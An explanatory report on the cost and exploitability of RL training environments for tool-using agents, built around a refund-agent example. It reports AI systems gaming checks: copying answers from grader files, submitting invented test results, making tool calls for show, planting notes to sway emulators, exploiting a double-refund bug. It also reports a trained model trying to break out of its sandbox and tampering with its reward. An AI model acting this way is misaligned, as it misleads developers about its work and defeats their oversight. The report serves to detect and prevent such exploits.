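*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) extends the idea of a shared failure by starting several new attempts from the point where an earlier attempt hit an error, so they differ mainly in how the agent responds to it. On a multi-turn test of tool use, this improved an eight-billion-parameter model's error recovery by 5.7% and its overall accuracy by 4.0%. The extra attempts require more computation, and the developer needs a way to return to the moment of the error, which a mock or a snapshot can provide but a live payment account cannot.

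## Counting the cost

Developers pay for the three kinds of tool at different times. Most of a mock's cost comes before training starts. An emulator takes little work to build, but the developer pays for every reply. Sandboxed software already exists, so the developer pays mainly for the memory that each copy occupies during an attempt. To compare these costs, a developer can calculate the cost per useful attempt for each tool, where a useful attempt is one that changes the model.

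### What one useful attempt costs

The cost of a useful attempt is

C = [(B + M) / N + A + S + G + W] / [(1 − f)(1 − z)]

- B is the cost of building the tools, tasks and graders, M is the cost of repairing them, and N is the number of attempts they serve before the developer retires them.
- A is the cost of the agent's own tokens in one attempt.
- S is the cost of answering the agent's tool calls, whether in sandboxes or in an emulator's tokens.
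- G is the cost of grading the attempt.
- W is the cost of GPUs that stand idle while tools respond.
- f is the share of attempts lost to faults. Of the remaining attempts, z is the share in groups where every attempt earned the same score, which makes every advantage zero.

Dividing the total cost by useful attempts, rather than all attempts, can double the cost per attempt. In *LEGO-RL*'s runs, faults such as timeouts and failed set-ups removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts, depending on which program ran the agent. Far more attempts were wasted because all eight in a group got the same score, which gives no training signal. With an agent program called OpenHands, this happened to 44.7% of groups in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the third. After subtracting the 2.4% of attempts lost to faults, about 54% of attempts were useful at the start and 47% at the end, so each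 useful attempt cost 1.9 times as much as an average attempt at first and 2.1 times as much later.

The share grew because the agent had learned to solve more of the tasks on every attempt, which also limits N. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time.

Larger groups waste a smaller share of attempts on hard tasks. If the agent solves a task 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, compared with 27% of groups of 64.

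A and S also change during training. In the same OpenHands run, the average attempt grew from 43,500 tokens to 90,900, mostly because the agent took more turns (83.1, up from 46.6). A developer who budgets for emulated tools based on the first day's attempts may therefore greatly underestimate the cost.

For software in a sandbox, S is small compared with the GPU cost. Yan and colleagues used list prices to estimate Amazon's sandbox costs at 1.7–4.0% of its GPU costs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *VenusRL*, their paper on a training system, that sandboxes made up more than 60% of their non-GPU costs over three months. The two figures are compatible because GPUs usually make up most of the total cost.

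As at Amazon, most of the reserved memory goes unused. Zhang and colleagues' sandboxes occupied only about 8% of a machine's memory on average. Their system admits new sandboxes based on how much memory the existing ones use, and lets copies from the same template share identical data. This raised the number of sandboxes on a 400 GB machine from 100 to 905, cutting the machine cost per sandbox by 89%. The shop's order system should suit this method because every copy starts from the same image.

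### GPUs that wait for tools

Suppose a training run for the refund agent has 2,000 tasks, 64 attempts at each and 20 tool calls per attempt. It makes 128,000 attempts and 2.56 million calls. An extra 100 milliseconds per call adds 71 hours of waiting across all attempts, and an emulator that takes two seconds to reply adds 1,422 hours.

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the same kind of calculation for a million attempts of 150 actions each. An extra 100 milliseconds per action adds 4,167 hours. They also timed a fixed sequence of 150 coding actions on four kinds of infrastructure. The fastest took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5, a difference of 5,316 hours over a million attempts. They work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, and their figures leave out the time the agent's model takes to write. The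 hours are for ordinary machines, which are much cheaper than GPUs.

Waiting becomes expensive when it also leaves GPUs idle. Suppose the agent takes six seconds to write each call and the emulator takes two to answer. If the trainer reserves a place on the GPU for the whole attempt, that place is idle a quarter of the time, and the agent's tokens cost a third more. Zhang and colleagues measured similar idleness in a coding workload. Each group of GPUs had places for 64 attempts, and on average only 76.5% of those places were active.

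The usual remedy is to let another attempt use the GPU while a tool runs. *Part II* (2025), which describes a training system called ROLL Flash, reports that this shortened training from 10.22 to 8.32 hours on coding tasks and from 13.37 to 8.44 hours on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

But this remedy requires more attempts in progress, and therefore more sandboxes. When Zhang and colleagues limited their system to 320 sandboxes, throughput fell to 81% of normal, and with 256 it fell to 51%. If sandboxes cost only a few percent as much as the GPUs, as at Amazon, cutting their number this far saves very little money and wastes a lot of GPU time. Grading can be delayed in the same way. With a cap of 32 prepared grading sandboxes, Yan and colleagues found that 50.9% of gradings had to wait for a new one, for a median of 38.6 seconds.

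The GPUs that update the model also wait for finished attempts to train on. In three of Amazon's campaigns, this waiting took up 65–78% of training step time. Half of the GPUs in those runs were reserved for updates, so about a third of all GPU time was spent this way. *LEGO-RL*'s trainer waited 41% of the time with one agent program and 66% with another.

Faster sandboxes would fix little of this, because the agent's own work, including its tool calls, took up 91.3% of *LEGO-RL*'s average 920-second attempt. Checking the result took 3.9%. Moving some GPUs from updating the model to generating attempts would probably help more. Slow grading can matter, though. In the steps that Yan and colleagues traced, waiting for tests to run took 8–11% of the time when each attempt needed one set of tests and 38% when it needed two.

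Faults cause the longest waits. *RollArt* (2025), another paper about a training system, reports that when environments timed out, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and resetting them took 78% of the time spent on attempts. The delays are worst when the system must finish every attempt in a batch before it starts the next. *LEGO-RL* describes one job run this way, which had 31 stalls between batches, with a median stall of 38.7 minutes.

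### What environments and tasks sell for

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, include some of the few public prices. They quote about $20,000 for a copy of a website, a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that vendors hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At $20,000 each, they would have cost at least several million dollars.

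Closer copies cost much more. One person Barber and Denain interviewed mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. In *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, the newsletter writer andersonbcdefg claims that AI labs regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of Salesforce and the software project tracker Linear.

Tasks are priced separately, usually at $200 to $2,000 each, though an unusually complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough for 150 to 2,500 tasks at the usual prices. A lab pays four to five times as much to be the only customer.

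At these prices, the refund agent's 2,000 tasks would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is at least 20 times the price of a simple mock, so who writes the tasks may affect the budget more than the choice of tools.

Newer reports describe a growing market but do not give unit prices. In 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds simulated environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said annualized revenue had passed $50 million and four of the five large American labs with closed models were paying customers. He also estimated that environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models.

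If Wu is right, an environment loses much of its value within a year, and N is smaller than a buyer might hope. He has an obvious interest in customers replacing their environments often. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that labs reuse for later models. Both may be true, because models can still learn basic navigation from a website copy after its harder tasks have become easy.

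Generated environments cost far less:

- *EnvScaler* (2026) reports about $1 for each mock service and $0.06 for each scenario, meaning a starting state with a task and checks.
- *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) generated 1,118 mock environments for agents that operate graphical interfaces, at a total cost of $302.12, or 27 cents each. About 17% of them failed the pipeline's own checks, but the team kept the last version of each so that it could compare training on the same tasks in the real apps.
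- A ClawEnvKit task costs about 8 cents, and Li and colleagues estimate that a person would need hours to build one.
- *Tev* (2026) avoids model fees for each new environment. Coding agents wrote each generator program once, and the researchers reviewed the code. From then on, a new seed produces a new environment in a median of 30 seconds of processor time, including a trial run of two reference solutions.

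A generator like *Tev*'s could produce 2,000 refund tasks in about 17 hours of processor time. The main expense would be writing and reviewing the generator, which the developer could spread over as many usefully different tasks as the generator can produce. The AWM services also cost less than a dollar each in model fees, but they have many bugs, so a price that leaves out human checking is a poor guide to what a correct mock costs. Barber and Denain's interviewees regard quality control as the hardest part of producing environments in large numbers. One founder said that protecting a grader against reward hacking takes many rounds of changes.

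### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

Some sellers argue that labs should spend much more on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compare the price of a task with the computing that a lab will spend on it. They published the argument on the site of Mechanize, a company that builds environments for AI labs, and the post ends by advertising jobs there. Their calculation has four steps:

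1. An attempt at a hard task will soon average 500,000 tokens. They estimated 100,000 for the hardest training tasks in August 2025 and assumed fivefold growth in a year, a rate that Epoch AI had observed.
2. A token costs $15 per million, the price that xAI then charged for output from its Grok 4 model. A company that uses its GPUs for training gives up the chance to sell their output at that price.
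3. Each task gets 64 attempts, the group size that DeepSeek used for its R1 model. One run therefore costs 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task.
4. A lab uses the same task in about five runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

If each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, the same method gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs. This matches their estimate that labs were already wasting money if they spent much less than $500 on a task.

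They conclude that labs should spend about as much on a task as on the computing used to train on it. Paying $100 for a poor task saves little if the lab then spends $2,400 training on it. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from procedurally generated tasks. About halfway through that year, Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. That range includes the $500 estimate but is below the predicted price.

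In an online discussion of the same question, one participant agreed with the principle but gave a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 in computing per hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize had assumed $7.50 per attempt. The participant thought Mechanize had overstated typical spending, perhaps by ten times or more, for three reasons. Labs also train on many smaller tasks, and API prices can be about three times what the computing costs the labs. Labs can buy more computing quickly but cannot easily find good environments to buy, so the participant thought spending on environments would probably stay around a tenth of spending on computing.

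Another participant replied that 500,000 tokens isn't especially long for hard software tasks, which often take millions. The published budgets are closer to the lower estimate. Barber and Denain cite reports that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The figures come from different companies, so their ratio is only rough.

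*LEGO-RL*'s experiments support part of Mechanize's argument. The developers started with 36,884 tasks from a public collection of coding environments and removed unsuitable tasks and ones that did not run properly, which left 21,681. They had a model attempt each remaining task four times. It never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%, so the developers kept 2,699 that it solved one to three times. To test whether this selection mattered, they trained one agent on 951 of the selected tasks and another on 951 random unselected ones. The first agent improved, and the second ended where it had started.

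Training on unselected tasks wasted compute, and the developers solved this by filtering the tasks. The filtering took four attempts at each of 21,681 tasks, or 86,724 attempts, which is more than the roughly 65,000 in a full training run of three passes with eight attempts per task. The developers used the selected tasks in three training runs with different agent programs, which spread the compute spent on filtering across those runs.

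For the refund agent, Mechanize's method gives a much smaller budget. An attempt with 20 short calls might contain 20,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents at $10 per million. At that rate, 64 attempts cost $12.80, and five runs of 64 attempts cost $64 per task. Spending the same amount on the task itself would pay for a generated task and perhaps an hour of someone's time to check it, but not for a task at the market price of $200 or more.

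### When an emulator costs more than a mock

The cost of emulation also depends on the 2.56 million calls in the refund agent's training run. Suppose the emulator reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300 for each call. Anthropic's launch announcement *Claude Sonnet 5* lists that model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input for the whole run costs $15,360 and the output $7,680. The total of $23,040 is close to the $20,000 price of one simple mock. The mock becomes cheaper than emulation after about 111,000 attempts, before the end of the first run.

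Emulating 200 carriers still costs $23,040, because the number of calls doesn't change. Buying 200 mocks at $20,000 each would cost $4 million, so the mocks would become cheaper only after about 174 training runs.

The $20,000 price is for a copied website, but a carrier's tracking tool may need only one or two operations. Emulating it with a model costs about $115 per carrier for one training run and $576 for five. A model can write a small tracking mock for about a dollar, so the mock is cheaper only if a person can find out the carrier's rules and check the code for less than the cost of emulation. At $60 an hour, that allows nearly two hours of work per carrier if the shop trains once and nearly ten if it trains five times. If only four of the 20 calls in each attempt go to a carrier, the limit for a single run falls to about 23 minutes.

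The emulator may also need the history of earlier calls, which makes its prompt longer each time. With n calls per attempt, a basic prompt of b tokens and h tokens of history added by each call, it reads

n × b + h × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens over the attempt. For 20 calls, a basic prompt of 3,000 tokens and 400 tokens of added history, this is 136,000 tokens instead of 60,000, and the bill for the run rises from $23,040 to about $42,500. Because the second term grows with the square of n, doubling the number of calls to 40 roughly triples the bill, to $126,000.

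A small open model would be a much cheaper emulator. Its price depends on who hosts it, so the second row of the table assumes $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. The last column gives the cost if every prompt reached 60,000 tokens, the limit in Simia.

| Emulator | No history | 400 tokens added per call | 60,000 tokens in every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 input, $10 output | $23,040 | $42,500 | $315,000 |
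| $0.10 input, $0.30 output | $1,000 | $2,000 | $15,600 |

Some model providers charge less for text that repeats from one prompt to the next, and most of a growing history repeats. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the $42,500 bill would fall to about $13,600. The discount applies only if the repeated text comes first in the prompt, so the developer should put the instructions and history before the new call. Checking the replies with a second prompt, as Apple's system does, raises the bill.

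The shop could train about 20 times with a small emulator for the $20,000 that one mock costs. But the formula for a useful attempt also includes attempts lost to faults, and a small model may lose more attempts that way. The next table compares each emulator with a $20,000 mock used for five runs, assuming no history and 20,000 agent tokens per attempt. It leaves out waiting time and groups without a signal.

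| Cost per attempt | Mock | Emulator at $2 and $10 | Emulator at $0.10 and $0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the tools | $0.03 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| The agent's tokens | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Tool replies | Under $0.01 | $0.18 | Under $0.01 |
| Grading | Almost nothing | $0.045 | Under $0.01 |
| Share of attempts lost | 2.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| **Cost per remaining attempt** | **$0.24** | **$0.48** | **$0.24** |

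A script can grade the mock's database. For the emulators, the table assumes that the same model reads the whole attempt and writes a 500-token verdict. The 2.4% is *LEGO-RL*'s lowest loss to faults, and the 11.4% is the share of attempts that Apple's emulator could not finish. The table counts a lost attempt as a full one, although many would end early.

The mock and the small emulator cost the same per remaining attempt here, and most of that cost is the agent's own tokens. If the small emulator lost 20% of attempts, its cost per remaining attempt would rise only to $0.26. Attempts in which it accepts a claim that the real carrier would reject do more damage, but they don't raise this cost because the formula counts them as useful.

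## Testing how easily each option is exploited

When an agent earns its reward by a trick, the developer wastes the attempt and then has to undo what the model learned from it. One person Barber and Denain interviewed said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Meeting this requirement was still the interviewees' top priority in early 2026, although models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. Making a grader sound still took many rounds of repair.

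### Where the exploits are

A sandboxed copy of real software has the same bugs as the original. Suppose the shop's order system checks how much of a charge can still be refunded when a request arrives, but records the refund a moment later. An agent that sends two requests at once can refund the same $80 twice, and a grader that scores the customer's satisfaction will reward it. The exploit would still work after the agent's release, because the shop uses the same software for its real customers.

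The setup can also leak answers. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a coding agent might look up a published solution or, if the developer prepared the project carelessly, open a later version that already contains the fix. For the refund agent, the setup script could leave a note in order 4417 that the refund went out last week. The agent would learn to read the note instead of the payment record, but real orders have no such notes.

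Mocks usually fail by accepting requests they should reject. If a mock omits the rule that a refund can't exceed the original charge, the agent can refund $200 on an $80 charge and satisfy the simulated customer, when the real payment service would have returned an error. Every task that uses the mock has the same gap, so an agent that finds it in one task can exploit it in all the others.

An agent can influence an emulator's replies because the emulator's prompt usually includes the conversation history, which the agent partly writes. Suppose the refund agent files a claim without proof of purchase and adds in the notes field that the depot has already approved it. A program would store the note and reject the claim, but an emulator may treat the note as fact and accept the claim.

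The problem is worst when the same model also grades the attempt, because it reads that the carrier accepted the claim and awards full marks. TRUSTEE, which gives all these roles to one small model, has this weakness. Liu and colleagues call the general problem circular validation.

The closest measured case involves an emulated user rather than an emulated tool. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training agents against a language model that played the user, with its replies set to vary either very little or a lot. When the replies varied little, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher, but its actual performance got worse. Performance held up when the replies varied more. *LOGIGEN* attributes the decline to the agent learning phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies.

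Perfectly repeatable replies could encourage the same exploit, so the emulator's wording should also vary between groups of attempts, though not within one.

### Tool calls made for show

Some exploits come from the reward and can arise with any kind of tool. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that answer questions by searching several sources. Developers typically train these agents with a reward of the form

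R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer

where R_format is for well-formed tool calls, R_answer is for a correct final answer, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither part depends on whether the agent used what the tools returned. Ma and colleagues call the result tool-call hacking: the agent makes valid calls and gives acceptable answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the replies.

Ma and colleagues describe two symptoms. First, the agent settles on a single tool. When they trained an existing system, DeepResearcher, with an additional source of information, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens the pages it found. Second, changing the tools' replies doesn't change the agent's reasoning. In one test, they replaced a tool's reply with the single word "content", and DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information. They report that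 this happened consistently but don't give a rate.

Their remedy gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each reply, the agent has to state whether the reply was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it relied on. The reward then has three parts:

- The agent earns +1 for a valid and consistent citation and −1 otherwise.
- The trainer tampers with the evidence and checks whether the agent's judgement changes. If the agent called a reply helpful, the trainer swaps the cited passages for irrelevant text, and the agent's estimated probability of "helpful" should fall. If the agent called it unhelpful, the trainer inserts an invented but relevant passage, and the probability should rise.
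- A separate model scores whether the final answer follows from the cited passages. As the agent improves, this score gradually gives way to one for correctness.

A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 67.2 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, compared with 61.7 for DeepResearcher with the same tools. On a similar set, 2Wiki, the scores were 78.0 and 67.4. Adding a useless tool lowered the model's score on medical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward, because the model had first learned from attempts written by GPT-5.

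The refund agent could develop the same habit. If most complaints in the training tasks concern refunds the shop has already made, the agent can look up any charge, ignore the reply and tell the customer that the money is on its way. A developer can easily test for this in a mock by deleting the earlier refund from the database and rerunning the task. An agent that reads the reply should now give a different answer.

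### How often models take an available shortcut

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often 13 models cheat when an honest solution is available. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged data sets. Each of these four kinds of task has six steps, which the agent attempts either separately or as a chain where later steps need earlier results. The agent has a command line, Python and a folder of files, but no internet access. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct result, and rules search the logs of each attempt for exploits, so an attempt can count as both correct and dishonest.

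In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files, found one that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two calls. In another, the agent had to prepare data and then train and test a model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, saw that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented test results with an empty model file.

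Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. V3, which was then trained mainly by imitating examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The gap appeared in all four kinds of work, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the result as an association.

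OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to high rates, since the two Claude models that scored 0% were also trained with it. All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same available exploits. A typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.8%) and R1-Zero (22.3%). In chained tasks, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself.

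Thaman then tested four ways of hardening the environment, separately and together. The middle column gives an equivalent for the refund agent.

| Measure | For the refund agent | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes that must carry through the steps | New refund and claim identifiers for each task, which the final answer must contain | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | The grader confirms that the agent looked up the charge before refunding it | 4.4% |
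| Less access to files | The agent's account cannot read the expected outcome | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict formats | The grader runs elsewhere and rejects malformed records | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after. If each of the four measures had independently removed its share of the exploits, about 1.3% would have remained, so together they did at least as well as expected from their separate effects. The 13 models' rates in the main comparison average 4.6%, so the 6.5% baseline probably comes from a different mix of runs.

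These figures describe finished models, whose behaviour doesn't change between attempts. In training, an exploit that succeeds once becomes more likely in later attempts, so even a 0.8% rate could grow.

### More attempts find rarer exploits

If each attempt has a probability p of finding an exploit, the probability that at least one of N attempts finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 finds a missing rule in the payment mock. The refund agent's training run has 128,000 attempts, so the chance that at least one finds the rule is about 72%. With ten times as many attempts, it is almost certain. To keep the chance at 72% in the larger run, the developer would have to reduce the exploit's rate to one attempt in a million. To bring the chance down to 5%, the rate would have to be one in 2.5 million for the original run and one in 25 million for the larger one.

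A faster environment therefore needs to be harder to exploit if the developer uses the speed to make more attempts. If the run only finishes sooner, the chance of finding an exploit stays the same. That chance also depends on how many tasks share the flaw. Only the 64 attempts at a task can exploit an answer leaked in that task alone, so an exploit that one attempt in 100,000 finds would turn up in about 0.06% of runs. A missing rule in the mock affects all 2,000 tasks.

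An exploit found once won't necessarily become common, because how strongly GRPO reinforces it depends on how many other attempts at the task succeed. A lone success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about +7.9. If half the attempts succeed, each success gets +1, whether it was honest or not. An exploit is therefore most dangerous in tasks the agent can't yet solve honestly.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that support this. The AI company trained a model with one billion parameters to write short texts, with a hidden bonus for using an arbitrary word, such as "silver". Half of the texts contained the word after 38 training steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, after 47 when it was so easy that the model already had full marks, and after 77 when it was moderately difficult and the model could improve gradually.

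The company also varied how often the untrained model used the bonus word. A word that started in 1.56% of texts was in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday", which started in 0.16%, reached 47.7% after 100 steps and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. But at 128 texts per step, the run would have produced about 20 texts containing "Tuesday" even without learning. An exploit that turns up in one attempt in 100,000 might never appear, and the experiment didn't test anything that rare.

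Larger groups waste fewer attempts on hard tasks, but they also expose flaws in those tasks sooner. If 1% of attempts at a task use an exploit, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one such attempt, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

### What a spoiled run costs

At 20 cents of agent tokens per attempt, the refund agent's run costs $25,600. If an exploit takes over halfway through and nobody notices until the end, $12,800 of that is wasted. With a 72% chance of discovery, the expected loss is about $9,200, assuming every discovered exploit takes over. At $60 an hour, preventing this would be worth up to about 150 hours of work. For a run with ten times as many attempts, the expected loss is about $128,000, because both the chance of discovery and the amount at stake rise.

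Protecting against exploits often requires little overhead by comparison. The network rules that Amazon's team added to its sandboxes lengthened start-up by about 1.5 seconds, or 53 hours over 128,000 attempts if each uses one sandbox. Those hours are on ordinary machines, and most of them overlap with other work.

The balance is harder to strike at a large lab that keeps adding environments. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 it undid three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after finding signs of reward hacking. By spring, it was building environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the pause, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and put them back only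 after repair.

Impossible tasks in a generated mock waste compute, but they may do more harm by encouraging the model to misbehave. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that it knew to be exploitable, then tested the model in scenarios where another language model simulated all the tools. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic also found that tasks that can only be solved by cheating contribute disproportionately to such behaviour, which is a good reason to repair or remove impossible tasks.

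### Four checks, in order

Before training, the developer should have a strong model attack the environment. The model gets the tools and a description of the grader, and is told to earn full marks without doing the task. Ordinary trial attempts are a weak substitute because they can miss rare exploits. If 1,000 attempts contain no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without an exploit. To test whether a sandbox is secure, Anthropic similarly recommends having the model examine the configuration for weaknesses, then try to escape under close supervision. For the refund agent, the attacker should get the hardest tasks, including some in which the right answer is to refuse, because Thaman found more cheating when honest work was harder.

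The next step is to run a short trial and read the highest-scoring attempts, starting with unusually short ones. An exploit often saves work, as when o3 made two calls instead of eight. The agent's written reasoning can also help. Among models that showed their reasoning in Thaman's study, 72% of exploit cases included an explicit justification, often describing the exploit as a way to save time. The rest did not, so the developer also has to check what the agent did.

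In Anthropic's case, the signs were in the model's writing. It addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Such signs only help if people act on them, and Anthropic later found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

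Then the developer should score the same attempts with two graders, one stricter than the other. Model and code graders can disagree, as GUI-GENESIS and AWM found, and so can two code graders. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule, such as "trains with a red car", that explains which ones travel east. A weak grader checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, and some models exploited this by listing the eastbound trains. A stricter grader renamed the trains and tested the same answer, so a real rule still worked but a list failed.

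Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of the same model, one with each grader. With the weak grader, a gap between the two scores opened partway through training and kept widening, while with the strict one it stayed close to zero. The experiment covers only one kind of logic puzzle, but the method also applies to the refund agent. The developer can take 200 high-scoring attempts, recreate their charges in the payment company's test mode and repeat their payment calls. At ten calls each and 30 calls per second, the replay takes a little over a minute, plus the time to create the charges. Any attempt that succeeds in the mock but fails in the test mode suggests that the mock is missing a rule.

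During training, the developer should watch for sudden jumps. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the share of texts with the bonus word rose from almost zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. Variation in the hidden bonus within a group peaked within two steps of the takeover, because about half of the attempts had found the trick. A developer usually doesn't know what the exploit is and so can't track it directly, but can track the average reward, the strict grader's score on a sample, and the number of calls and money refunded per attempt. If reward rises while the strict score stays flat, the developer should pause the run and read attempts from before and after the jump. Saving the model regularly limits how much training is lost.

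Telling the agent to avoid the exploit may not be enough. When Prime Intellect told its small model not to write about metals or metallic colours, "silver" took over sooner, at step 41 instead of step 64. A three-billion-parameter model showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Larger models may follow such instructions better, but Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A developer should therefore repeat these checks when training a stronger agent on an old environment.

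### Predicting when an exploit takes over

Some exploits are impractical to remove, such as an emulator's tendency to accept the agent's claims as true. For these, it helps to know how long training can run before the exploit dominates. *SIMHACK* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which the agent cheats in at least half of its attempts. The paper's method, also called SimHack, predicts this step without carrying out the run.

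Deng and colleagues trained models on programming problems with one of two known flaws. In one version, the model could write its own test function and pass by making the test meaningless. In the other, it could pass by hard-coding the examples shown in the problem. They found that the initial cheating rate doesn't determine when cheating becomes frequent, because models that cheated more at first sometimes took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied between runs with identical settings.

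SimHack doesn't simulate the model itself. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities: that an attempt is correct, that it cheats, and that it does neither. The prediction works as follows:

1. The untrained model attempts every problem many times, which gives the starting probabilities.
2. At each simulated step, SimHack draws outcomes for a group of attempts from the current probabilities and scores them relative to the group, as GRPO does.
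3. It updates the probabilities for all the problems according to S_next ∝ α · S + β, where S is a problem's current probabilities. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds the influence of what happened in other problems. Both depend on the outcomes drawn in the previous step.
4. It repeats the whole simulation 100 times, which gives a range of possible onsets.

SimHack learns how to calculate α and β from records of a few small training runs. In the main test, Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the onset for a four-billion-parameter model under eight training settings. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, or about 13% without the one setting that had an error of exactly zero, probably because cheating never reached half of the attempts within the run.

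Estimates based on five real runs per setting were off by 23.5%, because onsets vary widely between runs. SimHack also ranked the settings by risk more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model took about 49. SimHack therefore uses less compute than running the larger model once in each of three settings, not counting the compute needed to measure the starting probabilities.

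The predictions can also help a developer choose how to train. Cheating began earlier when training used more attempts per problem or started with the easiest problems. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to select four orderings of the same problems. In real training with these orderings, cheating took over, on average, 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. SimHack can also rank problems by how strongly cheating on one spreads to the others, which could help the refund agent's developer decide which tasks to repair first.

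Deng and colleagues tested SimHack only on small models and programming problems, with exploits they had planted and could detect automatically. The small runs have to contain the exploit, so SimHack can't predict abuse of an exploit that nobody has found. If the developer already knows that the payment mock accepts a second refund, adding the missing rule takes far less work than predicting when the agent will start to abuse the flaw.

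## What the direct comparisons found

The starting model had 32 billion parameters and had been trained on fixed screenshots. One copy of it practised in the live apps, where a vision model judged from the screen whether each attempt had succeeded. Two others practised in generated replicas of the apps, one graded by the same vision model and the other by code that inspected the replica's internal records. All three then attempted 149 new tasks in the live apps, and people judged the results.

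| Training | Live apps, judged by people | Generated copies, model grader | Generated copies, code grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.9% (55 tasks) | 63.8% | 38.9% |
| Live apps, model grader | 40.9% (61) | 63.8% | 44.3% |
| Generated copies, model grader | 41.6% (62) | 69.8% | 47.7% |
| Generated copies, code grader | 42.3% (63) | 71.8% | 49.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that training on the copies beat training on the live apps by 3.27%, a relative figure that amounts to two tasks out of 149. A score of 42% on 149 tasks has a standard error of about four points, or six tasks, so this test can't reliably rank the three trained agents. Even the eight-task gain over the starting model is uncertain. The experiment suggests that practising on copies worked about as well as practising on the live apps, which is useful because the copies were far cheaper to run.

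The design also separates the effect of the apps from the effect of the grader, which most of the other experiments mix. Switching from live apps to copies with the same grader gained one task, and replacing the model grader with code on the copies gained one more. The team could not test live apps with a code grader because it had no access to the apps' internal records.

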